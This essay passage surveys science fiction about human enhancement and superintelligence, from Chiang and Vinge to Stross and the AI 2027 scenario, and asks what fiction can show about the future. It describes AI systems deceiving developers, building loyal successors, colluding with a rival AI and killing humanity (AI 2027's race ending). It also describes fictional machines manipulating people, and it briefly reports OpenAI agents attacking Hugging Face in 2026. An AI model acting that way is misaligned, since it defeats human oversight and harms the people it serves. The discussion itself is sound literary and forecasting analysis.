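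In Chiang's story, parents can have an embryo treated so that the child will grow up metahuman. If the child then joins metahuman culture, its parents can no longer understand it, but if they keep it away, they deprive it of the only company that suits it. Almost no parents choose the treatment any more, though no machine has taken over and nobody has been harmed. Supporters of enhancing people first usually worry about whether a gifted generation would be kind and sensible, but parents in the story lose their metahuman children even though those children may be both.

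In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the people left behind don't know what happened to everyone else. At some point in the twenty-third century, everyone disappears except the few hundred people inside "bobbles", sealed spheres in which time stops. They come out to an empty planet and eventually gather about fifty million years later. Some think aliens killed everyone, and others think humanity turned into something greater. The last people to enter their bobbles have by far the most advanced equipment, but even they went in slightly too early to see what happened.

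The survivors can't tell whether the people who vanished went extinct or transcended, or whether they had any choice. Someone who refused enhancement during a real intelligence explosion might have similar difficulty telling whether an uploaded neighbour who had stopped calling was busy, transformed or dead.

### One small step at a time

Other writers take a character through the wall gradually enough for the reader to keep up. The best-known example is Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" (1989), whose heroine is an ordinary woman who at first has no wish to become anything else. In a short notice of the story, Leveau-Vallier (2016) describes how headbands, tiny robots in the body, rejuvenation and immortality come into her life one after another. She worries about each until she tries it, and then "it just didn't seem to matter".

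WordDisk's *Marc Stiegler* explains that most people in Stiegler's story would rather take a pill that mends a bad back than one that builds a computer in their forehead. They take the back pill first, and it makes the next one seem less strange. But many people lack the strength of mind to get through these changes. The heroine gets through them because she has an unusually secure sense of who she is, which also helps the rest of humanity stay calm when it meets an alien mind.

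A later story that took its inspiration from Stiegler's describes the steps in much more detail. Ngo, in *The Gentle Romance* (2025), follows a lonely programmer who dislikes the idea of an AI watching him through his glasses. Richard Ngo is an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. His hero goes through roughly these stages:

1. He switches on the AI assistant in his glasses, because using a different one for every app is annoying.
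2. He learns to read its messages as flashes of colour and shape, because a friend who can do this is much quicker at banter.
3. He uses a service that predicts what he would think after longer reflection. It becomes his "meta-self", which goes to meetings for him and warns him when he is being rude.
4. He has an implant put in his brain, so that he can remember what copies of parts of his mind have been doing.
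5. He and his wife, Elena, let their bodies die and live entirely as software.
6. The two of them merge into one mind, have children, and later join a hivemind with their friends.

His reasons are mostly ordinary, such as convenience, embarrassment and love. He thinks about the brain implant for weeks. By the time he gives up his body, the decision is easy, because his biological brain is the slowest part of him and he feels more alive when it is asleep. He would have objected when he still hated being watched, but he is no longer that person.

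Some readers loved the story, and others read it as horror, in which software gradually persuades a couple to kill themselves. The text supports both readings, mainly because of the meta-self, which starts as a prediction of what the man will think. When he begins to record only calm and gentle messages, the predicted voice becomes kinder, and he finds it easier to be kind to himself. This does him a lot of good, but it also means that the prediction helps to produce the person it predicts. In the opening scene, an AI tells him that he will look back and love his present self, and on the last page he does. A guardian that predicted whether someone would regret an upgrade could also be right because decades of its advice had shaped that person.

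Ngo takes consent seriously. Billions of people in his story keep their bodies, or upload and remain individuals. When the hivemind can't agree on whether to settle other stars, it splits apart so each member can decide individually. The man, alone for the first time in decades, wonders how he ever bore the loneliness and chooses at once. Nobody pressures him, but he has little separate life left to return to.

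Ngo says very little about what protects the people who stay as they are, or why the AIs don't take the man's job in the early scenes. He assumes that someone has solved alignment and restrained competition so that he can write about something else. He writes in *Book Announcement* that the stories in his collection all concern "the struggle to hold onto our identities" while technology changes radically.

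In Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), people have about nine hundred years to change. By the late thirtieth century, most of humanity's descendants are software living in virtual cities, while others have robot bodies or are still biological. The software people run hundreds of times faster than the biological ones but don't crowd them out, partly because Egan leaves out any runaway growth in intelligence.

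Some of the flesh people have rewritten their genes so thoroughly that different groups can no longer understand each other. A community called the bridgers has responded by altering its own members in a graded series, so that each can talk to the next and messages can pass along the series between groups. This is an attractive answer to the problem in Chiang's story, though an actual society might not find enough volunteers for the intermediate positions.

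Then two neutron stars collide, and the radiation will destroy life on Earth. Visitors from the software cities give only a few days' warning and offer to upload anyone who wants it. Many of the flesh people suspect a trick. They had centuries to decide whether to upload, but now, because of a deadline nobody chose, they must do it within days or die.

### Living under kind machines

A writer can also imagine machines becoming superintelligent while people remain recognisable to readers. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published from 1987, describe a civilisation thousands of years old run by superintelligent Minds. Its people can change sex, grow glands that release drugs on demand, and have stored copies of themselves revived after accidents.

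Everyone in the Culture has some enhancement, but most people stop well short of what is possible. In his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), Banks gives the usual lifespan as 350 to 400 years and adds that the Culture considers it bad manners to pretend that death isn't natural. The limit is only a custom, so anyone may ignore it. The Minds have customs too, and they look down on any Mind that reads a person's thoughts without permission, although no human could stop it.

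The books partly support Yudkowsky's complaint that the people of the Culture are minor characters in their own history. In Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988), a bored champion of board games travels to a cruel empire and brings it down by playing its national game. He goes because a machine has tricked him into cheating and then blackmailed him. Other machines have planned the whole campaign, though he believes he is making the decisions.

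Roger Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and put it online in 2002. In the novel, a machine called Prime Intellect follows Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a person or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It discovers how to control matter directly, and very soon it heals everybody and rebuilds the universe in a form it can manage more easily. It does this without a vote, and its programmer can't stop it.

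People can then have any surroundings they ask for, but they can't die. Prime Intellect made Caroline young again when she was more than a hundred years old and close to death. Centuries later, she fills her time by having herself killed as painfully as possible, knowing that Prime Intellect will always bring her back. She and the programmer eventually convince it that it has harmed the people it was protecting. It breaks down, and they are left on an empty Earth with no tools.

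Caroline's treatment is close to the case in which a superintelligence doses everyone through the water supply. In Bostrom's calculation she would count as a triumph, since she is healthy and has unlimited years ahead of her. A citizen of the Culture has much the same comforts. The main difference is that the citizen can leave by moving to another society, storing herself for a thousand years or dying.

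### Outcompeted in *Accelerando*

*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) follows the Macx family through the twenty-first century while other minds turn the planets into computers. Manfred Macx, the first of the family, keeps so much of his memory in his glasses that when a thief takes them, he can hardly work out who he is. Ngo's hero is never robbed, but he might have the same trouble if he were.

The novel's early stages don't look like a disaster. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, by Raemon, uses the novel as a rough forecast and quotes a passage in which a million outbreaks of self-copying machines threaten to overheat the Earth. A planetary immune system, built out of the old World Health Organization, contains them all. Then the economy moves on to "Economics 2.0", a way of trading too complicated for unaltered people. They could take part only by cutting out much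 of what makes them human, and most don't. Minds descended partly from corporations take over the inner solar system, and the family survives by moving further and further out.

Many readers took *Accelerando* for a celebration, but Stross explained in a 2013 blog post, *Crib Sheet: Accelerando*, that terrible things happen in the background and most of humanity dies. The Macx family's robotic cat is a superintelligence that finds people easier to manipulate when they think it is a furry toy. It has arranged many of the brave decisions the family makes throughout the book.

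Stross didn't expect any of it to happen. His 2011 essay, *Three arguments against the singularity*, complains of emails from people who assume from the novel that he is a believer. His short reply is "Santa Claus doesn't exist". The longer one takes up AI, uploading and the idea that we already live in a simulation:

- Human-like AI is unlikely because nobody would want it. Our intelligence evolved to help a primate survive, and a buyer has no use for a machine that gets bored, needs sleep or has motives of its own. Stross expects "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".
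- Uploading may be possible but would cause a religious war, since it treats the soul as something a machine can copy. Even if it worked, people who evolved in bodies would keep wanting a world like the one they had left.
- Nobody can disprove the simulation argument, so it is no help in deciding how to live.

The argument about AI has held up worst. Companies did want machines that serve, but a machine that works for hours unsupervised has to choose its own intermediate steps. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 even though nobody had wanted a machine with its own motives. A reader had already told Stross in 2011 that he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build a self-interested AI tomorrow if they could. The argument about uploading has held up better, but only because nobody has yet uploaded a person and so it hasn't been tested.

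The essay also quotes Moravec, who compared an uploaded person among streamlined AIs to someone in a heavy diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. A few people might make a living from human-flavoured art, but most would be under pressure to strip away whatever slowed them down, which is the pressure Economics 2.0 dramatises.

### Changing the laws of physics

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge takes the most drastic way round the problem by making the limit on intelligence depend on location in the galaxy. Near the centre, even human thought fails. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where people can think but nobody can build a superhuman machine or travel faster than light. Further out is the Beyond, which has faster-than-light ships and cleverer machines, and then the Transcend, where godlike Powers live.

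The zones let Vinge write the galactic adventures that he thought the singularity had ruled out. Anyone who wants to become a Power can travel outwards and try, while others can stay where no Power can function. People can choose how fast to change, and distance protects those who refuse, so they need no treaty or guardian.

But the protection isn't complete. Researchers working just inside the Transcend wake a hostile Power, which spreads through the Beyond and enslaves whole civilisations. The heroes stop it by extending the Slow Zone outwards over a huge region. This also wrecks the machines and strands the ships of countless worlds that had no part in the fight.

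As far as anyone knows, no zones like Vinge's exist. A political version would need an area where superintelligence couldn't operate, and somebody would have to enforce the boundary against minds much cleverer than their own. Vinge had to make the limit a law of nature, which suggests he thought the same result would be very hard to achieve by agreement.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, reads like a thriller, but they wrote it to predict what would happen, month by month. They backed the story with forecasts and data, and drew on war games and comments from more than a hundred people. They considered 2027 especially plausible, though some of them thought that later dates were more likely.

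In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its research during 2027. By the autumn, its staff have evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A Chinese rival is only months behind. A small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story branches on their decision.

In the race ending, the committee keeps going. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, everyone comes to rely on it, and it makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, and replaces it with systems whose reasoning people can read. The table compares the two endings on the four conditions for leaving people room.

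| Condition | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| People survive | No. The AIs kill almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. | Yes |
| The means of enhancement reach them | No | Partly. They get cures for many diseases and a generous income. |
| They choose whether and how fast to change | No | Within whatever limits the committee and its AIs allow |
| Whoever results is still them | No. The AIs store scans of the dead and breed tame, human-like creatures that approve of everything. | Yes, since they hardly change |

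The slowdown ending is much better, but people don't become posthuman on their own terms in it. A handful of people control the superintelligence, and everyone else depends on their good behaviour. On the last page, rockets leave to settle the solar system while AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people reflect on the meaning of existence, which humanity does for itself in Ord's long reflection.

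In *AI 2027*, the whole future depends on one committee meeting, which is partly a storytelling choice. A real company might drift into using Agent-4 more and more without holding a vote. Still, the scenario was written so that readers could check it against events as the months passed, which nobody can do with *Accelerando*.

### What a story can tell us

Fiction can show what it might be like to face a choice. One argument about gradual enhancement is that a person consents to each step. Stiegler and Ngo take the reader through the steps, and each one seems reasonable, even though the character would have refused the whole series on the first day. Whether that amounts to consent is a hard question, and reading the stories helps a person think about it.

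Stories can also reveal things people want but have forgotten to mention. Readers who find Caroline's life unbearable have learnt that they care about something besides health, safety and length of life. The parents in Chiang's story point to another omission, because most discussions treat enhancement as something that happens to one person at a time.

Fiction can't show how likely any of this is, as Yudkowsky argues in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. Characters can be ignorant, but an author has to decide what happens and can't give a probability for each version. His example is a hero who creeps through an alien spacecraft holding a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20%, and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%.

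Each detail that makes a story vivid also makes it less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten turning points, and each has an 80% chance of going as written given that the earlier ones did, the whole sequence has an 11% chance. *AI 2027* has many more than ten. It could still be right about the general direction even if some steps go differently.

Yudkowsky thinks people treat a film as a case from history, as though the events had happened on another planet, even though they seldom believe it is a prophecy. When somebody mentions brain–computer interfaces, they think of the Borg, the cold half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, and wonder whether the future will contain Borg. They don't ask what reason they have to think that implants make people less kind, even though nobody has ever seen a Borg.

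Yudkowsky also caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion of whether brain implants would raise intelligence much, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, who doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries. Tunç is at most weak evidence of what Vinge expected, and even that is doubtful, because Vinge apologised in a note published with the novel for making AI advance at what he suspected was a glacial pace. He had needed civilisation to last long enough for the plot to work.

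Almost every writer has that need, so fiction is biased towards futures in which people still matter. Bostrom, whom Yudkowsky quotes, asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and nothing replaces it. That may be far more probable than a war that human heroes win against robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Suppose half of all possible futures ended that way, and writers were ten times as likely to write about the other half. Sudden extinction would then appear in only one story in eleven, and a person who had learnt about the future from novels would badly underestimate its probability.

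The bias doesn't always favour hope, because a world where people are safe and contented is also difficult to write about. Banks set most of the Culture novels at the edges of his civilisation, among its spies and enemies, because so little goes wrong at home. The long reflection would be hard to dramatise for the same reason. The number of published dystopias is therefore no evidence that the future will be bad.

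Stross (2018) began his talk *Dude, You Broke the Future* by saying that his job was to "tell lies for money". He thinks the near future has become ridiculously hard to predict, whereas for nearly all of human existence people could expect life fifty years ahead to resemble life fifty years in the past. He is more bothered by very rich readers, and in a 2023 remark that Willison records, he complained that technology billionaires had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map".
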